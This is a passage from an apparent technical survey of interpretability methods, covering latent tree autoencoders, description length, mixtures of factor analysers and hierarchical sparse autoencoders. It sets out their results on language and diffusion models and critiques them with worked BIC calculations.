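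The tree search uses hill climbing and BIC, with seven moves. Five come from Zhang and Kočka's search, and the other two suit continuous data. "Pouching" combines two leaves into one, and "unpouching" separates them. Within a cluster, entries can be correlated only if they share a leaf. If the hidden variable above two entries has three states, pouching them adds three parameters, one covariance for each state. This can explain leftover correlation with fewer parameters than adding a hidden variable.

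The method alternates between training the networks and searching for a tree:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder to get a first set of codes.
2. For five passes through the data, adjust the networks by gradient descent and the tree's probabilities by a version of EM that works on small batches. The structure of the tree stays fixed.
3. Hold the networks fixed, encode the whole dataset, and treat the mean codes as observed data. Try moves that expand the tree, then relocations, then moves that simplify it, and repeat until the BIC stops rising.
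4. Go back to step 2 with the new tree.

BIC scores are comparable between two trees fitted to the same codes, but not between trees from different rounds, whose codes differ. If the encoder halved every number in a ten-entry code, for example, the log-likelihood of the codes would rise by 10 ln 2, or about 6.9, per record without any change in the clusters. An early search that misses a hidden variable also affects later rounds, because training then pushes the codes towards a tree without it.

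In a test on synthetic data, Li and colleagues generated 5,000 records with 100 observed variables each. The records came from four hidden numbers, two of which formed one pair of clusters and two another. The method recovered both pairs. They then compared it with four other methods on real data, by matching clusters to known categories:

| Dataset | Best of the other methods | Latent tree |
|---|---|---|
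| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| Reuters (news stories) | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| HHAR (human activities) | 81.3% | 85.0% |

The other methods had the advantage of knowing the correct number of categories, while the latent tree had to find its own.

With codes of ten entries, the search usually found only one hidden variable. With 20 entries, it found two for the digits. One divided the images by digit and the other by shape and pose, separating upright digits from tilted ones. For the photographs, it found four, which were harder to interpret. So the number of hidden variables depended on the length of the code, which the researchers had set by hand.

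The two groupings of the digits also overlapped a lot, with a similarity of 0.68 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The grouping based on digits had at least 13 clusters for ten digits, so some digits must have taken up more than one cluster.

### Description length

The number of features in a sparse autoencoder is the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary can usually reconstruct an activation equally well from fewer active features, so researchers who look only for sparsity will keep making it larger. At the extreme, each activation needs only one entry, but the dictionary explains nothing because it is just a list of every activation in the data.

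Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggested choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description length. Suppose we want to send the activations to someone else, to within a fixed error. We could send the dictionary once and then, for each activation, a list of the active features and their strengths. The description length is the total number of bits. With L active features, B bits for each strength and a dictionary of D features, each activation needs at most about

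L × (B + log₂ D) bits

The log₂ D is the cost of naming one feature out of D. A dense code is expensive because L is large, and an oversized dictionary is expensive because every active feature has a longer name. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three codes for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 whose activations have 768 entries, with B = 7:

| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
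|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because 7 was multiplied by log₂ D instead of added to it. The sparse autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure, but the comparison favours it because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

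Doubling this dictionary to 50,000 features would add one bit for each active feature, or 65 bits per token. The larger dictionary would give a shorter description only if it reached the same error with 62 or fewer active features per token.

These figures leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Those bits correspond to BIC's penalty, because writing down a parameter as precisely as N samples determine it takes about ½ log₂ N bits. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers at 13.3 bits each, which adds only 2.6 bits per activation when spread over 100 million activations. With a realistic dictionary, description length therefore limits the number of features mainly through the bits needed for the codes, which BIC doesn't count.

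Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on the MNIST digits by training autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error. They calculated the description length more exactly, from how often each feature took each value. The narrowest autoencoders learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

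Minimizing description length can also limit feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose two concepts, A and B, each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one feature for each concept, or three features that are never active together, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three features always give a sparser code, because an input with both concepts activates one feature instead of two. But if the concepts are independent, encoding which features are active takes 0.94 bits per input with two features and 0.95 with three, so minimizing description length favors two features. If 8% of inputs contain both concepts, the three features take 0.69 bits, so it favors the split.

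A short description isn't enough for interpretability, since a compressed file is short but unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that we can understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder allows this because its decoder adds up one vector per feature. Some tree-structured autoencoders allow it too. The main practical drawback is having to train a set of autoencoders to compare them.

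### Regions instead of directions

A sparse autoencoder treats each feature as a direction that means the same thing everywhere in the space of activations. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the space into regions instead, each with its own directions. They used an existing statistical model, the mixture of factor analysers:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here x is the activation and k is a discrete hidden variable that gives its region. Each region has its own centre μₖ and its own factor model. The columns of Wₖ are the region's main directions of variation, and z gives the position along them. The noise ε can differ in size between entries of the activation, but not between regions.

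Because of the rotation problem, the data determine only the flat subspace that the columns of Wₖ span, not the individual columns.

Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixture model to activations from two layers in each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they collected 100 million activations and trained three mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, for a total of 12. They set the initial centres by clustering a sample of 4 million activations, then maximised the likelihood by gradient descent.

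One region in Llama covered film and television genres, and its directions separated fantasy, sitcoms and detective stories. Another contained only uses of the word "National", with separate directions for sports leagues and government committees. With more regions, a larger share were narrow like the "National" one, but most of Llama's regions were still broad even when there were 32,000.

However, neighbouring regions often share a theme, so the number of regions isn't the number of concepts. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and asked a language model whether each one shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

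Shafran and colleagues didn't use an information criterion to choose any of these sizes. They gave each region ten directions as "a practical tradeoff" between capturing variation and keeping training manageable. The appendix on training compares ways of placing the initial centres but gives no rule for choosing the number of regions. The held-out reconstruction error was still falling at 32,000 regions, though more slowly. It was lower than that of existing sparse autoencoders at two of the four layers and higher at the other two.

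They also measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighted by vector length, and found 96% for the mixtures and 29% for sparse autoencoders. But the two figures come from different tests. For the mixtures, student annotators judged whether the position within a region put an activation among similar examples. For sparse autoencoders, a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the features matched the context. A mixture also gives only two vectors to interpret, the centre of the region and the position within it, while a sparse autoencoder gives one for every active feature.

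### Do the regions carry information the model uses?

Shafran and colleagues used two benchmarks to test whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. The test changes that part and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. RAVEL uses facts such as the continent of a city, and MCQA uses the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The last column of the table shows a supervised method, DAS, which learns from examples which directions to change:

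| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

For this test, Shafran and colleagues replaced the large mixtures with new ones of several sizes, from 25 to 250 regions, trained on the benchmark's own data. The scores they reported are from the best combination. Choosing the size by its benchmark score makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

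A single factor analyser, which doesn't divide the space into regions, did as well as the mixtures on RAVEL. On the multiple-choice questions it scored only about 35 for both models. Only the multiple-choice results are therefore evidence that dividing the space into regions helps.

Shafran and colleagues did test the large mixtures on steering, which means changing an activation to push the model's output towards a concept. They moved activations towards the centre of a region and had a language model rate the resulting text for relevance and fluency. The mixtures' median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders for Gemma and about a third higher for Llama, although the mixtures did worse at one of Llama's two layers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. Increasing the number of regions didn't consistently improve steering, so these results don't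 help us choose how many to use.

A later benchmark, *MAXBENCH*, gave less favourable results. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods can represent concepts with many instances, such as animals or days of the week. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, steered a model towards them, and scored the output from 0 to 2. To score well, the outputs had to be fluent, follow the original instruction and mention the concept. Together they also had to cover a wide range of instances, so a representation of animals that produced only dogs would score badly.

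Averaged over six concepts in Gemma-3-1B, mixtures of factor analysers scored 1.40 and sparse autoencoders 0.99. Methods that fitted one flat subspace to sentences about the concept scored between 1.54 and 1.59. For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues reported results for four models:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
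| Sparse autoencoder | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| One factor analyser for the concept | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |

The single factor analyser had an advantage because it was trained on sentences about days, while the mixtures and sparse autoencoders were trained on general text. Appapogu and colleagues also trained their own mixtures and used only one region for each concept. If a mixture had put weekdays in one region and weekends in another, a single region would miss some of the days. A mixture that split a concept this way would score badly even if it described the activations well, which could explain some of the low scores.

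Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing where a concept lies in activation space. In Gemma-3-1B, drawing points equally in all directions around a concept's average activation scored 1.39, almost the same as the mixtures. This method did much worse in the other three models, so the directions mattered there too.

### Using BIC to split and group features

Two methods do use BIC to choose the number of mixture components. MonoQPM fits Gaussian mixtures to split an image model's feature when it stands for more than one concept. FEGA fits directional mixtures to the effects of features, which group the effects by direction instead of size. It also checks whether the groups are stable, which is sensible because a better BIC score doesn't guarantee that another sample would give the same groups.

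Small mixtures suit BIC reasonably well. If each sample is a single number, another Gaussian adds a mean, a variance and a weight, so three parameters. With 1,000 samples, the extra Gaussian has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 10.4 to improve BIC. We can compare mixtures of one to ten Gaussians in seconds, even when we start EM many times for each. The mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained are much larger, and so is the penalty for each region.

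### The penalty for one more region

Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, so a new region with ten directions adds 4,096 parameters for its centre, 40,960 for its directions and one for its weight, or 45,057 in total. Allowing for rotations would remove only 45 of these. With 100 million activations, BIC's penalty is ½ ln 100,000,000, or 9.21, per parameter, so the penalty for the region is about 415,000 nats (the usual unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms).

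This comes to only 0.004 nats per activation, so any region that raises the average log-likelihood by more than that improves the BIC.

A new region mostly helps the activations inside it, though. With 32,000 regions, the average one contains 3,125 activations, so the penalty is 133 nats per activation. That is still modest in so many dimensions, at 0.03 nats per entry. The region would offset this penalty by reducing the noise variance of its activations by about 6% in every entry.

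The reconstruction errors that Shafran and colleagues report allow a rough guess at what BIC would have chosen. At one of Llama's layers, the squared error fell from 0.051 with 8,000 regions to 0.045 with 32,000. If the noise variance fell in the same proportion in every entry, the log-likelihood would rise by about

½ × 4,096 × ln(0.051 / 0.045) = 256 nats per activation

The penalty for the 24,000 additional regions is about 100 nats per activation, so BIC would select the larger mixture and might well select an even larger one. This is only an estimate, since the errors are rounded and come from different text than the training data. Finding the mixture that BIC selects would require training several more, each with more than a billion parameters. Singular BIC would penalize surplus regions less, so it wouldn't stop the number of regions from growing either.

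### When the components have the wrong shape

The results that justify using BIC to choose the number of components assume that the model describes the shape of each component correctly. A mixture of factor analysers treats each component as a Gaussian cloud around a flat subspace, but a language model's activations need not have this shape. For example, the activations for days of the week tend to form a circle, which the mixture can only cover with several flat patches.

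A simpler example is a concept with a single numerical value, spread evenly over an interval instead of following a bell curve. One Gaussian fits the values fairly well, but its average log-likelihood is 0.18 nats lower than that of the true distribution. Two Gaussians, each covering half of the interval, reduce this gap by about 0.07 nats. With 1,000 samples, the second Gaussian raises the log-likelihood by 68, far more than the penalty of 10.4. BIC therefore selects two components for one concept, and with more data it will select three and then four.

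The same thing can happen with regions of activations. Suppose the existing regions have slightly the wrong shape, and adding one with 45,057 parameters would improve the average log-likelihood by 0.01 nats:

| Activations | Rise in log-likelihood | BIC's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 | 363,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 415,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000,000 | 467,000 |

BIC rejects the region at 10 million activations and accepts it at 100 million, although the model and its concepts are the same. This happens because the rise in log-likelihood is proportional to N, while the penalty grows only with ln N. The number of components BIC selects converges to the true number if the assumed shape is right, but it can keep growing as we collect more data if the shape is wrong. This growth may be why the latent tree autoencoder needed at least 13 clusters for ten digits.

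The sample size also overstates how much information the data contain. BIC treats every activation as an independent sample, but neighbouring tokens in a text share its topic and style, and the network computes each activation partly from the tokens before it. If our 100 million activations were 10 million different ones, each repeated ten times, they would contain no more information than the 10 million, but the likelihood would count each one ten times and BIC would accept the region it should have rejected. Real texts are less repetitive than this, so our activations are equivalent to somewhere between 10 million and 100 million independent samples.

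Testing on held-out text would help with this second problem, provided that we hold out whole documents. If tokens from the same document are in both halves, a region that describes only that document will seem to generalise. But held-out text doesn't solve the problem of shape, because two Gaussians predict evenly spread values better than one, even on new data.

The accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion (2026) instead allows for components that are slightly wrong. For each component, we measure how far the data assigned to it depart from the model's assumed shape, for example by the average loss in log-likelihood per sample. We then choose a cutoff for tolerable departure, add up the excess over it across the components, and select the smallest number of components that minimizes this total.

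With a cutoff of 0.2 nats per sample, one Gaussian is enough for the evenly spread concept, because its loss is only 0.18. Now suppose there are two concepts, each following a bell curve, with centres eight standard deviations apart. One Gaussian would lose 0.72 nats per sample, which is above the cutoff, and two would lose nothing, so the criterion would choose two. More data make these average losses more accurate without making them larger, so the choice stabilises as the sample grows. Repeating every activation ten times wouldn't change the averages.

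The cutoff is hard to choose. With a cutoff of 0.8, the criterion would merge the two concepts into one, and we can't determine the right value from the activations alone. We would need other evidence of how far a single concept can depart from a Gaussian, such as examples labelled by people. Small errors also add up in high dimensions. A loss of only 0.01 nats in each of 4,096 entries comes to about 41 nats per activation, and a cutoff large enough to allow for that could also cause the criterion to merge two concepts that differ in only a few directions.

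## 2025–2026: Learning feature hierarchies inside language and image models

When a larger dictionary splits a feature, the new features are often special cases of the original. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. These can form a tree with the broad feature as the parent, and three groups have built autoencoders that learn such trees during training. Other researchers have asked under what conditions the features are identifiable, and whether a second training run would find them again.

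### Splitting and absorption

In feature absorption, which is closely related to feature splitting, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for female names that responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", because another feature detects that name.

Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose a language model represents any female name with the vector p, and adds c if the name is Lily. An autoencoder could have one feature with direction p for all female names and another with direction c for Lily, but both would be active whenever Lily appears. If the Lily feature has direction p + c instead, the general feature can stay off for that name and the reconstruction is equally good.

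Many researchers treat splitting and absorption as defects of the dictionary. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent both by introducing Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so it keeps its broad features while the larger ones add detail. Luo and colleagues instead see splitting as direct evidence that the language model organises its concepts hierarchically.

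Splitting alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because it can happen without one. In the earlier example, replacing the features for two independent concepts with "only A", "only B" and "both" gave a sparser code. Better evidence would be narrow features that are active only where the broad one is and that share its meaning.

### A small autoencoder under each feature

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built the tree into the autoencoder's design. A top-level autoencoder keeps the 32 most active features for each activation. Each top-level feature has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 child features, which runs only when the parent is active and keeps only the most active child.

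The output is the sum of the parents and their children. For a corgi, the parent could supply the direction for dogs in general, and the child could add what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Earlier research had found that language models represent categories roughly this way. Each child keeps the same parent throughout training, so training only determines what the parent and its children represent, not which parent each child belongs to.

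Muchane and colleagues trained these autoencoders on a billion activations from the language model Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level features. Some of this improvement comes from extra capacity, because up to 32 children can be active in addition to the 32 parents. But the small autoencoders need little computation because they work in only four or eight dimensions. With 64 children per feature, the hierarchical autoencoder matched a standard one that needed four times as much computation.

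It also had less absorption, and its features depended less on the language of the text. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active features at the end of each version. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

The evidence for the hierarchy itself is a set of examples. One parent feature responds to marriage and has children for divorce and engagement. Another responds to the Bay Area and has a child for Stanford. Stanford is a place within the Bay Area rather than a type of it, so the links can represent different kinds of relation.

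### Four dictionaries trained together

The hierarchical sparse autoencoder (HSAE) of Luo and colleagues consists of four autoencoders, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each is trained to reconstruct the whole activation with about 50 active features. A feature in one autoencoder can have child features in the next larger one.

Two additions to the training keep parents and children consistent. The first is a parent-child loss:

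‖parent's output − sum of its children's outputs‖²

A feature's output is its direction multiplied by its strength. If a parent contributes (3, 1) to the reconstruction and its two children contribute (2, 0) and (0.5, 1), the children add up to (2.5, 1) and the loss is 0.25. Luo and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.01 before adding it to the usual reconstruction and sparsity losses.

The second addition replaces randomly chosen parents with the sum of their children when the smaller dictionary reconstructs the activation. If the children are a poor substitute, the reconstruction gets worse. Luo and colleagues give a perturbation rate of 5%, presumably meaning they replace 5% of the parents, although their formula as printed would replace 95%. Both additions treat the children as an alternative to the parent, so a corgi feature in HSAE has to represent the whole dog. Muchane and colleagues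 instead add the child to the parent.

Every 5,000 training steps, each feature below the top level gets a new parent, the feature in the next smaller dictionary whose encoder weights are most similar to its own. The 20% of features with the weakest matches stay outside the tree, because some concepts may not belong under a broader one.

Luo and colleagues trained HSAE on 100 million activations from Gemma 2-2B and compared it with four standard autoencoders of the same sizes, matching children to parents after training to build a tree from these. The HSAE links were more consistent on each of their measures. One measure counts the errors made by predicting that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. The result was 21.3 for HSAE, 22.2 without the random replacement and 29.7 without the parent-child loss. This test favours HSAE, because HSAE's training directly encourages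 parents and children to agree. A language model that read examples of each feature's contexts also judged more of the HSAE pairs to be hierarchical, and this evidence is more independent of the training objective.

The tree had little effect on the quality of the features in the largest dictionary, except that it reduced absorption:

| Measure (higher is better) | HSAE | Standard autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
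| Variance explained | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.922 | 0.844 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.869 | 0.861 |
| RAVEL | 0.654 | 0.661 |
| Sparse probing | 0.873 | 0.855 |

One of the trees starts with a feature for references to time. It has one child for days and another for longer periods. The days feature has children for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day. Luo and colleagues caution that such labels oversimplify what the features respond to, and that a child can be active when its parent isn't.

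### Moving children to where the errors are

In Tree SAE, as in the design by Muchane and colleagues, a child feature can be active only if its parent is. Cao and colleagues found that this condition isn't enough to make the pair a hierarchy. One feature in their experiments was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it covered nearly every context in which many other features were active. Another feature responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for political words qualified as its child.

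They therefore added a reconstruction condition, which requires both the parent and the child to point towards the child's concept. They estimated that concept's direction by training a linear classifier to detect the contexts in which the child is active. The time feature had a low score for the political words and high scores for its real children.

The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. A feature for numerical prefixes such as "mono-" and "poly-", which responds to the token "Mon", pointed more closely towards the concept of Monday than the time feature did. But it can't be Monday's parent, because it isn't active in every context where Monday appears.

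Tree SAE has two or four layers of features. During training, the first layer has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can, then the first two together, and so on. Cao and colleagues show that this encourages parent features to point towards their children's concepts.

Some features never become active because their parents rarely are. The method moves these features to new parents at intervals, starting at 3,000 training steps. For each parent, it adds up the reconstruction error whenever that parent is active, then divides the total by the number of children the parent would have to get a share per child. It distributes the children so that the smallest share is as large as possible. This is the D'Hondt method, which some countries use to allocate seats in parliament. For example, if three parents have total errors of 60, 30 and 10 and there are four children to place, the first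 parent gets three children, for a share of 20 each, the second gets one, and the third gets none.

Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAE with three other autoencoders of the same size, trained on GPT-2 activations. They took 100 parents from each and checked whether both members of each parent-child pair were among the five features closest to the child's concept. Tree SAE did considerably better, as we would expect, because its training encourages this. It was about as good as a Matryoshka autoencoder on splitting, absorption and interpretability. It reconstructed the activations better than both the Matryoshka and a standard autoencoder, but less well than one based on the matching pursuit algorithm. It also had more inactive features than the others, which the researchers attribute to the rigid tree.

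### Sizes set in advance

Before training, Luo and colleagues choose the four dictionary sizes, Muchane and colleagues choose the numbers of parent and child features, and Cao and colleagues choose the size of each layer. None of the three methods has a likelihood-based rule for when to stop adding features.

These choices partly determine the shape of the tree. Each HSAE dictionary is twice as large as the one above it, and 80% of its features get a parent, so the average parent has 1.6 children whatever the language model contains. The share of features left outside the tree, 20%, is also set in advance, so it doesn't measure how many concepts stand alone.

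Tree SAE most resembles the earlier searches, because it puts children where the errors are largest. Zhang and Kočka likewise added hidden variables where the current model left the most dependence unexplained. But they added a variable only if the improvement exceeded a penalty, whereas Tree SAE places a fixed number of children even if no parent needs another.

### Wholes as effects of their parts

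In a latent tree, the parts of an object are independent of one another once we know what the object is. But even when we know that an object is a bicycle, the position of its wheels depends on the position of its frame. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore reverses the tree's arrows, making the whole an effect of its parts.

Suppose a picture contains a wheel and a frame, each equally likely to be on the left or the right, independently of the other. Suppose also that only pictures with both on the same side show a bicycle. Among pictures of bicycles, we can then infer the frame's position from the wheel's. The two causes have become dependent because we selected the pictures by their common effect, the bicycle. Kong and colleagues call this a selection model. They defend drawing the arrows from the parts to the whole by appealing to causal minimality, the principle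 that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. A model with arrows from the whole to its parts would need many extra links between the parts.

They prove that the distribution of images and their text descriptions determines the visual concepts at every level, under four conditions:

- The image contains enough information to determine the concepts at each level, through a smooth and reversible function.
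- The probability densities of the concepts are smooth.
- Changing a whole affects its parts in sufficiently different ways. For a whole with n parts, this requires n + 1 values of the whole.
- For every part, there is a set of wholes that have only that part in common.

The last condition concerns sparsity. Bicycles and cars might share only wheels, which would separate wheels from handlebars and doors. To identify handlebars, we would also need something like a jet ski, which has handlebars but no wheels. If knights and horses always appear together, a model will learn them as one concept.

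The proof first uses the text to identify the most abstract visual concepts, then works down one level at a time. It recovers each concept separately, except for its name and the scale on which we measure it, which is a stronger result than recovering a subspace that several concepts share. However, the result holds only if no concept in the learned model has more parts than the corresponding true concept, and we don't know how many parts the true concepts have.

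### Steering a diffusion model

Kong and colleagues tested these ideas on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell, two diffusion models that generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from an early, a middle and a late step, and used statistical independence tests to link the features. In one graph, a feature for a cat's whole face came from the early step, one for the centre of the face from the middle step, and those for the eyes and mouth from the late step.

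The most active feature in the early step typically covered 53% of the image, compared with 27% in the late step. Turning off the early feature also changed the final image much more than turning off the late one. Kong and colleagues take this as support for a hierarchy, but an early change has more steps in which to spread, so it could have a larger effect even without a hierarchy.

For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activation or subtracted it. Strengthening the whole-face feature changed the cat's face and fur, while the eye feature changed only the eyes. They also used steering to stop Stable Diffusion from generating nudity. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector still found it:

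| Benchmark | Original model | Kong and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 0.66 | 1.99 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 88.1 | 1.05 | 0.70 |

Kong and colleagues say their method was best on every benchmark, but their own figures show that it was not best on Ring-A-Bell. On a fourth benchmark, eight other methods have lower figures than theirs, although five of those methods have exactly the same figure as on I2P, so these may be copying errors. Their method had almost no effect on image quality for ordinary prompts.

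Using the levels seems to help with image editing. When the researchers used them to add mountains to landscapes, the edited images had a similarity of 0.91 to the originals, compared with 0.83 for a sparse autoencoder that ignored the levels and 0.84 for editing by text alone.

These experiments are good evidence that the features affect the images, but the theorem doesn't cover these features. It limits how many parts each concept has, while the sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active in one image. A feature could be active in only 1% of images and still link to hundreds of others across the dataset. Kong and colleagues describe the second limit as an approximation to the first but give no bound on the error. The theorem also assumes a model that reproduces the distribution of images exactly, but the autoencoders were separate models trained to reconstruct activations.

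### Log-probabilities of concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from the way a language model predicts the next token. The model computes a vector f(x) from the preceding text x, and compares it with a vector for each possible token. Liu and colleagues assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, generate both the text and the next token. Under three conditions, they prove that

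f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b

Here ℓ(x) contains the log probability of every value of every concept, given the text x. A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. For example, if tense is one of the concepts, ℓ(x) includes ln P(past | x) and ln P(present | x).

The first condition is that the token vectors vary in enough directions, and the second is that the text almost determines the concepts. The third, which is hard to accept, is that any two tokens imply nearly the same distribution of concepts. If the text is in the past tense 90% of the time when the next token is "was", but only 10% of the time when it is "is", the two distributions differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third condition requires this difference to approach zero as the text becomes more informative about the concepts.

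Even if the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't identify the concepts. As in the rotation problem of factor analysis, many solutions fit equally well, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They choose one by assuming few concepts are present at once. Theorems on sparse dictionaries give conditions under which a sparse solution is unique, but Liu and colleagues don't show that language models meet them.

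The result does suggest a different autoencoder. The logarithm of a concept's probability is zero when the concept is certainly present, so pushing these logarithms towards zero would favour the presence of concepts instead of their absence. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty to an approximation of the probabilities. Using 27 pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, they compared the new method's features with the estimates of classifiers trained to detect the change. The correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 for the best version, and 0.6 to 0.7 for standard sparse autoencoders. Across 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new features often did better, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

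The theorem also applies only to the last-layer vector from which the model directly predicts the next token. All three tree-structured autoencoders used activations from earlier layers.

### Training again with a different seed

If the features are identifiable, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones, and we can check this without knowing the true features. The runs differ only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

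A common test compares the directions of the features in the two dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired if its cosine similarity to some feature in the other run is above 0.7. A similarity of 1 means identical directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.7 is far above chance, but paired features can differ in direction by up to about 45 degrees.

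In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on activations from Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. Those that keep a fixed number of features active were less consistent across seeds than those trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

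The agreement depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, so researchers could screen features without training several autoencoders.

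For trees, it also matters whether a feature gets the same parent each time. Muchane, Luo, Cao and their colleagues don't include this comparison in their main results. If 64% of features recur and parents recur independently of their children, both ends of a link recur 41% of the time. With Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30%, both ends recur 9% of the time. Even when both features recur, the link between them may not.

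Unstable features may still reflect something in the network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied a synthetic model in which some of the true features span several dimensions. Different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different directions, just as rotated sets of factors span the same space along different axes.

In real language models, they found that the stable features accounted for most of what the autoencoder contributed to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The 70% of features that Paulo and Belrose couldn't match may therefore matter less than one would expect from their number.

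### When a shovel is yellow

A feature can also be unreliable within a single trained autoencoder. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. If features stand for concepts, the second sentence should keep the features for the shovel and add features for yellow.

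Absorption could explain some of this, if a feature for yellow shovels replaced the general one. But Matryoshka autoencoders, which should reduce absorption, had the same problem. Many of the lost features had been active on the noun in earlier layers, up to about 60% in the middle of the network. The network may therefore have used the information before the layer where it seemed to disappear.

The result from Bolik and colleagues matters for tree-structured autoencoders, though they didn't test any, because a parent feature should stay active as a description becomes more specific. In Tree SAE and the design by Muchane and colleagues, switching off a parent also switches off all its children, so if the shovel feature switched off, any feature for a particular kind of shovel would too.

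### Labels, repeated runs and causal effects

A readable label summarises the contexts in which a feature is active. Labels are useful for finding features, but Muchane and colleagues avoided general automated scores for them because earlier work had found such scores misleading, particularly for abstract features. We also can't tell from a label whether another run would find the same feature. Gerasimov and colleagues could describe many unstable features by the surface patterns that triggered them, even though other runs didn't reliably find those features.

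Reproducibility is evidence that a feature doesn't depend on the random starting weights. But two runs that share data and a preference for sparsity can make the same mistake. For example, both might learn a feature that activates on every female name except Lily.

To test whether a feature has a causal effect, we have to change it and observe the output, as Kong and colleagues did with the cat's face. An effect doesn't show that the network itself uses that feature as a unit, because moving an activation in many other directions would also change the output. If two features span a plane, for example, we could steer the model along any direction in that plane.

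Even a feature that meets all three standards may not represent the concept we think it does. A feature for female names could have a sensible label, appear in every run and change what the model writes about Mary and Jane, but fail for Lily. We would discover this only by testing the feature on that name.
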